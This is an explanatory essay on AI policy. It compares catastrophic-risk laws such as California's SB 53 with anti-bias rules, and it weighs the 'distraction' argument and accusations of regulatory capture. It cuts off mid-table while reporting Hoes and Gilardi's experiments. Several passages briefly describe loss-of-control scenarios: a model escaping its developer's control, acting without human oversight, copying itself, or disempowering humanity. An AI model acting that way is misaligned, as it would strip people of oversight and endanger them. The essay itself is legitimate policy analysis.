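# AI rules against human extinction and AI rules against bias: how they are weighed against each other and against fears of regulatory capture

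## The two kinds of rule and the meaning of regulatory capture

Supporters of two kinds of law on artificial intelligence (AI) have competed for attention since 2023. Catastrophic-risk rules aim to prevent mass death, very large damage or the loss of human control over AI, with human extinction as the extreme case. Bias rules aim to prevent or expose unlawful or unfair differences in how automated systems treat groups of people, for instance when software ranks job applicants or scores loan requests. Supporters of each kind have accused the other side of drawing attention, money or legislation away from the more important harm (the distraction claim). Critics have also accused AI companies of steering one or both kinds of rule to their own advantage. Economists and political scientists call this regulatory capture, but they define the term more strictly than its use in AI debates suggests.

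### What each kind of rule covers

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, is a typical catastrophic-risk rule. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an AI model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm note, contrasts this focus with "more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation,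 or privacy concerns". Most state AI laws and bills in the United States instead concern bias, discrimination or the deception of consumers, according to another firm's note, Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*.

The word "extinction" does not appear in SB 53's definition, and few laws anywhere use it. Legislators instead set thresholds in deaths and dollars. The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 set them at 100 deaths or $1 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). (Hochul signed an amended version in March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* traces the steps in between.) Human extinction would pass either threshold, but so could a chemical release in one town. The term "extinction laws" therefore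 describes only the worst case that these laws cover.

One federal statute, a 2022 act now in Title 6 of the U.S. Code, defines "existential risk" as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. It requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk and to report to Congress every ten years. It covers threats including pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes and emerging technologies, but puts no duty on AI developers. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a 2026 bill by Sanders and Casar, comes closer to a direct prohibition. It would outlaw, among other things, systems capable enough to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". The bill is not law; Senator Bernie Sanders announced the plan that September, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

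Bias rules address a harm that affects one person at a time and repeats across thousands of decisions. They borrow two ideas from older discrimination law.

Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, in which an employer, lender or landlord treats someone worse because of race, sex or another legally protected characteristic. A company that sets its software to reject women commits disparate treatment, just like a manager who rejects them personally.

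Disparate impact occurs when a practice that is neutral on its face disadvantages a protected group, regardless of intent. For example, a hiring tool that favours applicants who live near the office can have this effect in a segregated city. Under US employment law, the employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary to the business.

Most disputes over biased algorithms are about disparate impact, because few companies instruct software to discriminate. The more common worry is that a system trained on past decisions will learn the bias in them.

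The two kinds of rule also apply to different parties. Catastrophic-risk rules apply to the developer, the company that trains the model. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* points out that New York's act does not regulate deployers (the organisations that put a system to use) or ordinary users as a separate class. Bias rules apply mainly to deployers such as employers, banks and landlords, though some also cover the vendor.

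SB 53 applies to developers that cross a compute threshold of 10^26 operations in training, or a hundred million billion billion additions and multiplications. These companies are usually called frontier developers, and the heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. A bias rule applies to a deployer based on the type of decision, typically a consequential decision, which is one with a large effect on a person's access to work, credit, housing, health care or the like. Such a rule can cover even a simple scoring formula. The same general-purpose AI model, a model usable for many tasks, can therefore come under both regimes, with its developer answering for the risks of weapons and loss of control and an employer answering for how the model screens résumés.

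SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they test for dangerous capabilities and respond to them. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The law does not set a level of safety that a model must reach. Bias rules more often require a comparison of outcomes between groups, a notice to the applicant that software is involved, or a way to contest the result.

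The difference in evidence between the two kinds of rule may matter most for the politics. SB 53's opening findings refer to a "concern" that advanced systems "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks". Support for that concern comes from capability tests, from incidents well short of the legal threshold, and from reasoning about systems that do not exist yet. Bias shows up in records of a tool's past decisions, and anyone with access to them can compare how often the tool selected members of each group. The employer or the vendor usually holds these records, however, and several bias rules exist mainly to get them disclosed.

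### Capture, from Stigler to Carpenter

Both kinds of rule raise suspicions of industry influence. The law paper *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes this objection to calls for AI rules on safety, fairness and privacy alike. It argues that lawmakers who know little about the technology turn to experts who work for dominant companies with a stake in the rules.

The theory behind the suspicion dates from 1971, when the Chicago economist Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries as a rule acquire regulation, and that it is "designed and operated primarily for" their benefit. He listed four favours that firms seek from the state: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures that hurt substitute products or help complementary ones, and price-fixing. Existing firms have reason to prefer control over entry to cash, because a subsidy attracts new firms,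 which then share it. Stigler's example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, the former US airline regulator, which had not allowed a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Voters put up with such arrangements because each loses only a little and has little reason to study them. The industry, however, gains a great deal and can repay a political party in votes and money.

Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks threatened the railways on short hauls and much less on long ones. If railway interests influenced the limits, states with longer average rail hauls should have allowed heavier trucks. They did, and so did states with more trucks on farms and better roads. Those three variables accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana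 set a limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways, but 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one.

George Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese observe in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but it established the idea of capture that most people have in mind. The AI version is capture by exclusion, in which established developers obtain licensing requirements or costly safety duties that a start-up cannot meet.

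Knowing who gains from a rule does not establish who arranged it. Stigler thought we should deduce a law's true purpose from its effects, but Carpenter and Moss (2014) reject this in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. Every regulation moves money around, so anyone looking for winners will find some. Useful rules can also favour big firms. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman: the United States' requirement that new drugs be proven safe and effective, and the bank rules that followed the 2008 crisis. Large firms bear both more easily than small ones. So a safety rule that costs a small AI laboratory proportionally more than a large one does not by itself show capture.

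Carpenter and Moss also show that the classic evidence for capture can be weak. Generations of scholars quoted an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a railway lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the federal railway commission, because it would come to share the railways' view. The letter records one interested man's prediction, not what the commission did. In *Conclusion*, the same volume's closing chapter, Moss and Carpenter describe how historians re-examined a 1927 refusal to widen the radio broadcast band, long a textbook case of capture by existing stations. The historians found no evidence of improper influence by broadcasters, and every major interest group, including listeners, had supported the decision.

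Carpenter and Moss define capture as regulation being consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges capture should offer an account of the public interest that others could prove wrong, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry acted deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of that move.

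Under this definition, capture can involve weak rules as well as strict ones. Firms can press for exemptions, delay, feeble enforcement or no law at all, which Carpenter and Moss call "corrosive capture" and which can more plainly be called capture by weakening. One of their examples is preemption, the override of state law by federal law. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies issued rulings that stopped states from applying their mortgage laws to federally chartered lenders. Moss and Carpenter think pressure to shrink regulation is now probably much more common than pressure to expand it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which is critical of a central AI regulator, similarly states that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for rules that shut out competitors.

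Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter put this in a line of algebra. Let B be a rule's benefits, K its costs, C the damage that capture does to it, and η the smallest net benefit that would justify having the rule. Capture is strong when it turns a worthwhile rule into one not worth having:

B − K − C < η, although B − K ≥ η

Otherwise it is weak. Suppose a rule has benefits of 10 and costs of 4, with η at zero. If capture destroys 3 of the benefits, the public is still better off than with no rule; if it destroys 7, the public is worse off. Even then, if firms have weakened the rule, replacing it with a stricter one may be better than repealing it. People who object to an AI rule because industry helped shape it often skip this step.

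### Influence and capture in AI policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) applied this literature to AI in *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?* They define capture as a policy outcome that is contrary to the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers through particular mechanisms. By this definition, it is not capture when companies persuade a legislature to pass a good rule, or when a legislature writes a bad rule without industry influence. Some influence is useful, because regulators need information that only companies hold. Reiss (2014) had earlier objected that the label "capture" condemns a close relationship between industry and regulator in advance and so hides its benefits. Wei and colleagues cite figures for Washington, where the number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% in 2023 and industry had hired 85% of them. These figures are evidence of influence,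 but they do not show whether the policy outcome was contrary to the public interest.

For their own study, the team conducted 17 interviews with AI policy specialists in January and February 2024. The specialists were current and former congressional staff, academics, people at think tanks and advocacy groups, and a few Europeans. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewer showed the experts a table of possible channels of influence, invited them to add others, and asked which mattered most at the time.

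| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What the experts described |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer which harms and remedies officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners, briefings, trade associations |
| Academic capture | 10 | Company money and computing power shape university research |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold facts about models and training data, or publicise flattering ones |
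| Status | 7 | Officials defer to technical insiders and admire well-known executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Campaign money, speaking invitations |

Most of the experts feared that rules would be too weak or that there would be none. Only three discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that the aim was to exclude competitors. One said that developers had not yet sold their products successfully and so had no market to defend. That reason dates from early 2024, and California's $500 million revenue threshold would make little sense if developers still sold so little. The other thought that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. Most interviewees did not believe that industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though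 many disliked how much influence it had.

Some experts also feared that industry would push regulation to overemphasise some public goals at the expense of others. Companies could use either extinction or bias to draw attention from the other. One AI ethics researcher interviewed complained that firms treat demographic diversity in generated text and images as the "holy grail" of AI ethics, which leaves aside labour, inequality and who holds power over the systems. The researcher also thought that attention to chatbots and image generators leads people to ignore police, military and surveillance uses. If a company deliberately drew attention to one harm to escape a good rule on another, and succeeded, accusing it of distraction would be the same as accusing it of regulatory capture.

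Enforcement came up less often, but the study's clearest example involving bias rules was about enforcement. A grantmaker recalled that Facebook had enabled racially targeted housing advertisements, and said that companies had broken long-standing rules online for as long as ten years because enforcers neither understood what was happening nor had the capacity to act. The grantmaker's account does not show whether Facebook helped cause this failure, so it could be an example of capture or only of incapacity.

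The study does not support much more than this. Wei and colleagues did not sample at random, and they approached nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They asked only about harmful industry influence. The counts show in how many interviews a channel was treated as important, not how much it changed policy, and showing people a list of channels probably prompted some of the answers. No government in the United States, Britain or the European Union was yet enforcing a rule on general-purpose AI. The study also contains little about the businesses that bias rules mostly regulate, which are the vendors of hiring software and the employers and lenders who buy it.

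### Four questions for each case

The result of a test for regulatory capture should not depend on the interests of the person applying it. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* (2022) covers 41 US Food and Drug Administration regulations and guidance documents. Interest groups involved in the same decision disagreed about whether industry had captured it, even when given the same definition of capture, and groups that had not got what they wanted were more likely to say it had.

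The public interest is also hard to define. Engstrom (2013) notes that any claim of capture depends on a guess at what regulation would have looked like without it, and that one can defend virtually any policy as good for the public. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests using the intent that Congress has put into statute as a proxy. That works tolerably for bias rules, because American law has forbidden discrimination in hiring, housing and lending for about half a century. It works badly for catastrophic-risk rules, because legislators are only now writing the first AI statutes of that kind, with companies involved, and the statutes may reflect those companies' interests.

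With those cautions, four questions can go to every law, bill and order alike.

1. What was the outcome? It may be a strict rule, an exemption, a delay, a law that nobody enforces, or no law.
2. Who pushed for it? A company's gain is not enough, and neither is its public position, since Wei and colleagues report that many firms which support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.
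3. Through which channel did they push? Lobbying records and drafts can establish this for advocacy; for agenda-setting or status the evidence is nearly always weaker.
4. Was the outcome against the public interest? The answer has to state which account of the public interest it assumes, and compare the result with what lawmakers would plausibly have done without the pressure.

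## The 2023 statement on extinction risk and the reply that it distracts

The distraction claim turned into a public quarrel between March and June 2023. The quarrel began with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They also wanted new AI regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, audits, liability for harm, and watermarks on synthetic media. They worried about propaganda, lost jobs and "nonhuman minds" that might one day replace us, but did not mention bias or discrimination. More than 30,000 people eventually signed.

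The letter's first reference was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 critique of large language models. Gebru, Bender and colleagues, who wrote that critique, objected to the letter within days. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), they blamed it on longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to people who may live in the far future. They said this view ignores harms already under way, such as the exploitation of workers, synthetic media that reproduce "systems of oppression", and the growing power of a few companies. They wanted regulators to make those companies disclose their training data and to hold them accountable for their products' outputs. They agreed with the institute about watermarks, which they had proposed themselves. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote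 the critique, called "ignoring active harms right now" a privilege that some people do not have.

In May 2023 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google and began to warn about the dangers of AI. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, replied that his warnings were science fiction presented as science, and that people should focus on present-day problems.

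Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May for a US or global agency to license the most powerful AI systems, as PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) reported. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing, Altman wanted models to pass safety tests before release, for example on whether they can copy themselves, and wanted outside experts to audit the results. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licences were for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most mental work, and not for "what these models are capable of today". Christina Montgomery of IBM asked the same senators for something much closer to a bias rule. She wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology, and to make companies in high-risk uses assess their systems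 for bias.

Two weeks later, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement signed by hundreds of people. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) counted more than 350 signatories, including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed, but Yann LeCun of Meta, who had shared computing's Turing Award with them, did not. The statement proposed no law. In the press release, the center called it "crucial" to address the harms that people already felt. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, said elsewhere that systemic bias was an urgent risk and that societies could manage several risks at once.

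The journal *Nature* still objected in a June 2023 editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

### The distraction claim, premise by premise

Critics seldom laid the argument out in steps, so Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, did it for them. Slightly rearranged, it has four premises:

1. Attention, money and legislative time are scarce.
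2. Talk of extinction takes them away from harms that AI already causes.
3. Law follows attention, so rules on present harms come late or never.
4. AI companies gain from this and encourage the talk.

The team rejects most of this. One of its seven members, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so there is reason to check the argument rather than trust it.

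The distraction argument's easiest premise to accept is that resources are scarce. Mark Riedl, an AI researcher, objected to the May statement because research funding and attention are limited, according to Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, replied to the *Nature* editorial that people can worry about two things at once. That reply is more convincing for a journal's readers than for a legislature, where committees have limited hearing days and bills need sponsors, staff and floor time. Some work can address both concerns. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, described how outside experts tested GPT-4 before its release for both hateful content and information about weapons. This is a company's account of its own work, but if it is accurate, one exercise covered both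 kinds of harm.

The critics of 2023 had little evidence beyond the volume of press coverage that warnings about extinction displaced other concerns about AI. Swoboda and colleagues cite a December 2023 blog analysis by Erich Grunewald, which found that Google searches on AI ethics and funding for AI ethics organisations had held steady or grown. This is suggestive at best. ChatGPT had just made every AI topic more popular, so AI ethics could have held steady while its share of the total shrank, and nobody can observe how 2023 would have gone without the warnings. Survey experiments by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi are a better test, because they measure how such warnings affect readers' other concerns.

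Swoboda's team concedes that there is a trade-off. Someone worried about current models might spend money on removing bias and abuse from the training data, while someone worried about extinction might see that as a waste of money.

The team cites two politicians on the question of whether law follows attention. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. So these officials had not dropped present harms for future ones. But deepfake bills are not rules against bias, and a critic could answer that discrimination lost attention to both deepfakes and extinction risk.

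*Nature*'s editors thought that the image of an all-powerful AI benefits companies by attracting investors and weakening the case for regulation. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT's success explains that more simply. They add that tobacco and energy companies have usually played risks down, and that a company which frightens lawmakers invites more regulation. They are less convincing when they doubt that AI companies steer the debate towards future risks at all, because Altman told the Senate that the licences were for future systems. They also note that no laboratory joined the six-month pause that a letter had called for two months before the statement. Three of the companies' chief executives did sign the statement, which required nothing of them.

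Still, talk of extinction is a distraction only if it displaces bias laws, whether or not companies profit from it. If it does displace them, rejected applicants are just as badly off even if OpenAI gains nothing. A company's profit may be a scandal in either case, but it does not make the talk a distraction.

*Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) attacks the *Nature* editorial on different grounds. The philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. Hospitals already work this way when they test many healthy people with chest pain to avoid missing heart attacks. Courts lean the other way and let some guilty people go, because convicting the innocent is worse. Price offers commercial flying as a rough standard for AI. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, the risk is around one in 10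 million per flight, and he would treat that as an upper limit for a technology that threatened the whole species. He concludes that anyone who wants to set the extinction risk aside needs very strong evidence, which he thinks *Nature*'s editors could not have had.

This is a good argument against dismissal, which the editors had invited by writing of "fearmongering narratives", but a weaker answer to the claim about distraction. A reader could accept Price's points about heart attacks and aircraft and still think that extinction got too many front pages in 2023, because his principle does not settle how a Senate committee should divide ten hearing days. He grants that limited time and money force choices, and recommends studying both kinds of risk together. Price once headed Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and his co-author in 2023, Matthew Connelly, was then its director.

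### The reverse claim: bias rules leave extinction unaddressed

The same premises also support a case against bias rules. Legislators get few chances to pass an AI law. Bias rules are easier to pass, because discrimination is already illegal, its victims can testify, and a tool's records can reveal it. So lawmakers pass one, tell voters they have dealt with AI, and move on. Auditing a hiring tool does nothing to stop someone using a chatbot to design a pathogen. A later legislature can also strengthen a weak bias law, whereas humanity probably gets only one chance with a superintelligent AI, as Swoboda and colleagues point out elsewhere in their paper.

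Few people put the claim this bluntly in 2023. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, came closest when he remarked late in the Senate hearing that "we've hardly talked at all about long-term risks". Altman agreed that most of the time had gone to current risks. He called that appropriate but asked the senators to make time for long-term risks too.

The evidence for displacement is as weak here as on the other side. Near the end of the hearing, Senator Josh Hawley listed the harms of generative AI he had noted: lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of behaviour and opinion, and damage to elections. He then asked, "Did I miss anything?" The list included neither discrimination nor extinction, though other senators had raised bias. At this hearing, at least, chatbots and elections took time away from both harms.

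The design of the law supports the reverse claim better than the division of attention does. Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate uses. If Congress had adopted only her plan, a developer could have trained a model of any power without a safety test, since training is not a use. Hirono pointed out the difficulty when she said that a person can use the same tool to write a joke or to commit election fraud. Altman's licences had the opposite gap, because they would not have covered the simple scoring formula that a landlord uses to reject tenants. A legislature that adopts only one of these designs leaves out the other harm, however much attention each harm received.

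Brauner and Chan (2023) argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that work on AI's present problems could also help prevent extinction. That seems right for things both aims need, such as auditors with access to models, but comparing hiring rates between men and women doesn't seem to help prevent extinction. Anyone who answers the distraction claim by saying that attention is not a fixed quantity cannot consistently complain that bias rules use it up.

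Sætra and Danaher borrow the idea of two traps from a 1989 article on risk management. The first is the "non-perception" of real threats to existence, and the second is conjuring up imaginary ones. The Center for AI Safety feared that governments were falling into the first trap, while its critics feared that governments were about to spend years on an imaginary threat.

### Weighing the harms by expected loss

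Risk managers usually compare different kinds of risk by likelihood and impact. Sætra and Danaher tentatively place AI's risks on a grid of these two measures. They rate extinction through runaway AI as low in likelihood and very high in impact. They give bias a lower overall impact but consider it extremely likely, and it already happens.

Multiplying likelihood by impact gives an expected loss. Let N be the number of people alive, p the probability that AI causes extinction over some period, and r the share of that risk that a rule removes. Then:

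expected lives saved = N × p × r

If 8 billion people face a 1% risk of extinction, a rule that cuts the risk by a tenth saves 8,000,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 8 million lives in expectation. The rule lowers the risk from 1% to 0.9%, so in 999 cases out of 1,000 it makes no difference to whether humanity survives, and in the remaining case it saves everyone. This calculation counts only people alive now, so one can take extinction seriously without longtermism, contrary to what Gebru and colleagues implied. Counting future generations would make the figure far larger.

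All three inputs are illustrations, and the answer moves a long way when p and r change:

| Extinction risk without the rule | Effect of the rule on that risk | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | cuts it by a tenth | 80,000,000 |
| 1% | cuts it by a tenth | 8,000,000 |
| 1% | cuts it by a thousandth | 80,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | cuts it by a hundredth | 8,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | cuts it by a tenth | 80 |
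| 1% | none | 0 |
| 1% | raises it by a hundredth | −800,000 |

The risk of one in 10 million is Price's standard from aviation. The negative figure allows for the possibility that a safety rule backfires. Altman himself warned the senators that regulation might slow American companies and let China or someone else move faster, which would raise the risk if the faster developers were also less careful.

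These numbers are relevant to bias rules only if the two kinds of rule compete. If a legislature can pass both, it should judge each on its own merits, and the 8 million figure is not a reason to oppose auditing hiring software.

Suppose, though, that only one of the rules can pass, and that the bias rule would prevent 100,000 wrongful rejections of job applicants a year for ten years, or a million in all. Saving 8 million expected lives would do more good than that, even if we count every rejection as a death. If the catastrophic-risk rule would save only 8,000 expected lives, as in the table's fourth row, the result depends on whether 125 wrongful rejections are worse than one death. If they are, the bias rule does more good. But if passing the catastrophic-risk rule has only a one in ten chance of blocking the bias rule, the expected number of additional rejections falls to 100,000. The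 bias rule's supporters would then have to hold that 12 or 13 rejections are as bad as a death.

The reverse claim works the same way. If passing the bias rule has even a 1% chance of defeating the catastrophic-risk rule, the expected loss is 80,000 lives on the original figures. No one knows whether those figures are right, which weakens what would otherwise be a powerful argument.

### Three objections to the calculation

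The 1% figure cannot be based on data about how often AI causes extinction, because nobody has any. Price argues that officials always work with rough probabilities drawn from experts, and that doing nothing is also a choice. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals in cold weather. According to the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the accident report, NASA's managers aimed for a risk of disaster of one in 100,000 per launch, while engineers he asked put it at about one in 100.

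The example supports Price's point about listening to engineers, but it also shows that informed people can disagree widely about risk, even for a machine that has already flown. If a rule removes a tenth of the risk, the formula gives 8,000 expected lives saved with one of those two numbers and 8 million with the other.

Price also considers Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises a reward so enormous that even a minute chance of it seems worth the money. If tiny probabilities of vast outcomes count in full, anyone can win any argument by claiming high enough stakes. Price replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are very far from tiny. He may be right, but the critics dispute those probabilities. He also says little about r, how much of the risk a licensing agency would remove, which may be even less certain. People have argued for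 years about how likely extinction is, but any value for r is close to a guess, and the result depends on it just as heavily.

Another objection is that we should not add up these harms at all. An employer who rejects someone because of race wrongs that person, and cannot defend the decision by showing that it saved lives elsewhere. On this view, a bias rule protects a right, and it is a mistake to weigh that right against expected deaths. Sætra and Danaher report a related complaint, that measuring risks "objectively" is itself a political act, because whoever chooses which risks to measure has already favoured some people's concerns. The objection succeeds against anyone who would use the 8 million figure to justify repealing a discrimination law. It helps less when a legislature is deciding which bill to debate next, because the legislature needs some basis for choosing and the people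 a catastrophe would kill also have rights.

The last objection is that a sum over 8 billion people treats everyone alike, regardless of who bears the harm. Gebru and colleagues listed people they say AI already harms: migrants at automated borders, gig workers, artists whose work companies have taken, and workers traumatised by filtering the output of generative systems. These harms fall repeatedly on people who had little to begin with. Extinction would kill them too, so it still matters under this objection, but the weights can change. If an injury to someone already disadvantaged counts three times as much, then in the example with 8,000 expected lives the bias rule comes out ahead as long as a death counts as fewer than 375 rejections, rather than 125.

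Gebru and colleagues also wanted the people on their list to have a say in the decisions. This demand is about procedure, so adjusting the calculation can't meet it. But who takes part may still affect the calculation. Sætra and Danaher cite research showing that people's perception of risk varies with gender, ethnicity, age and education, so a different group of experts might well have started from an estimate other than 1%.

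### The first accusations of capture

Some critics thought the extinction warnings were a deliberate attempt to influence the law. According to Sætra and Danaher, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson called the May statement "openly regulatory interference". She suggested its real purpose was to slow, misdirect or pervert the European Union's AI Act, which was still under negotiation. She also accused "the elite" who had signed of wanting to build regulatory institutions that would consolidate the status quo. She was therefore alleging both capture by weakening, in Europe, and capture by exclusion.

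Others, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, alleged only exclusion. On 6 June he published the essay "Why AI Will Save the World", in which he argued that the free market should decide AI's future, according to his firm's summary in Andreessen and Casado (2023), *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado*. He used an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle, who observed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists because they thought drinking was wrong and the bootleggers because they sold more when the legal shops closed. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that in Andreessen's version, the Baptists are the people spreading a "moral panic" about AI, and the bootleggers are those who take advantage of it.

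In October LeCun wrote that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry", in a post that Futurism and DailyAI both quoted. He feared that if regulators killed off open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify, a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would control what everyone reads and sees. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and once taught Altman, made a similar argument to *The Australian Financial Review*. According to Business Insider, Ng thought that large technology firms were spreading the "bad idea that AI could make us go extinct" so that governments would impose tough rules that shut out their competitors.

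*Nature*'s editors and Andreessen agreed that the companies gain from fear. The editors thought fear weakens regulation and wanted more rules on present harms, while Andreessen thought it produces too much regulation. A company could want light obligations in Brussels and strict licensing in Washington, but anyone accusing it of this would need evidence that it wanted both.

Altman had answered the charge of exclusion before most of these people made it. He told the Senate that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and a few other leaders, and that Congress should spare start-ups, researchers and open-source projects. Licences would apply only above a compute threshold or, preferably, a threshold of dangerous capability. This would have protected small companies, but not a start-up that grew enough to challenge OpenAI. His testimony also does not show what OpenAI's lobbyists asked for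 in private. Marcus, who testified alongside Altman, vouched for his sincerity and supported a licensing agency, but warned of regulatory capture, in which a show of action changes nothing and keeps "the little players" out.

Hawley was more sceptical and said that agencies usually "get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". He preferred to let people who had been harmed sue the companies. Marcus replied that lawsuits can take a decade. Lawsuits also require an injury first, so they work better against biased hiring than against the risk of extinction.

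Swoboda and colleagues reply to the accusers that many signatories of the May statement were academics and others with no company to protect. Price adds that attacks on a messenger's motives matter only if they bear on the credibility of the warning. Both points are closer to Yandle's story than Andreessen's use of it is. OpenAI's possible profits do not prove Hinton wrong about AI, just as the bootleggers' profits did not prove the Baptists wrong about drink. The story also applies to bias rules. IBM had already released toolkits that help developers deal with bias, so a duty to assess systems for bias would probably have cost it less than it would have cost a rival starting from nothing, though nobody at the hearing called that capture.

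Those who alleged regulatory capture also had interests at stake. LeCun worked for Meta, which gives its models away and would have been hurt by limits on open models, and Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups. These interests do not refute their claim, but they fit a pattern among groups that dealt with the US Food and Drug Administration, where those that had not got their way were more likely to allege capture.

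The 2023 case does not establish regulatory capture, because Congress did not create the licensing agency that Altman asked for in public, under oath. At most, the companies attempted capture, mainly through agenda-setting, and whether licences would have served the public remains an open question. Bryson's charge about Europe is harder to dismiss, because the EU later passed a law whose terms companies had tried to change.

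After Altman's proposal, LeCun made the same accusation against Anthropic, as The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* reported. By July 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described the people with the most money and computing power as the ones "lobbying hardest for regulation". OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had the lawyers and security teams to handle a complex certification process, but most start-ups and open-source developers did not.

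## Experiments and surveys that test the distraction claim

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about extinction make ordinary readers care less about harms such as bias. The two political scientists, from the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in all. They preregistered each experiment, which means they filed their hypotheses and methods in advance so that they could not pick an analysis for its results.

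### Three experiments with headlines

Each experiment had four groups. One group read five headlines, with short introductory texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about harms AI already causes, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

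In February 2024, 3,000 Americans rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi came to think that this "capability" question mixed likelihood with impact. So in May they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons two separate questions, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In June another 4,800 Americans answered all three questions.

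The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines, measured against the control group.

| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
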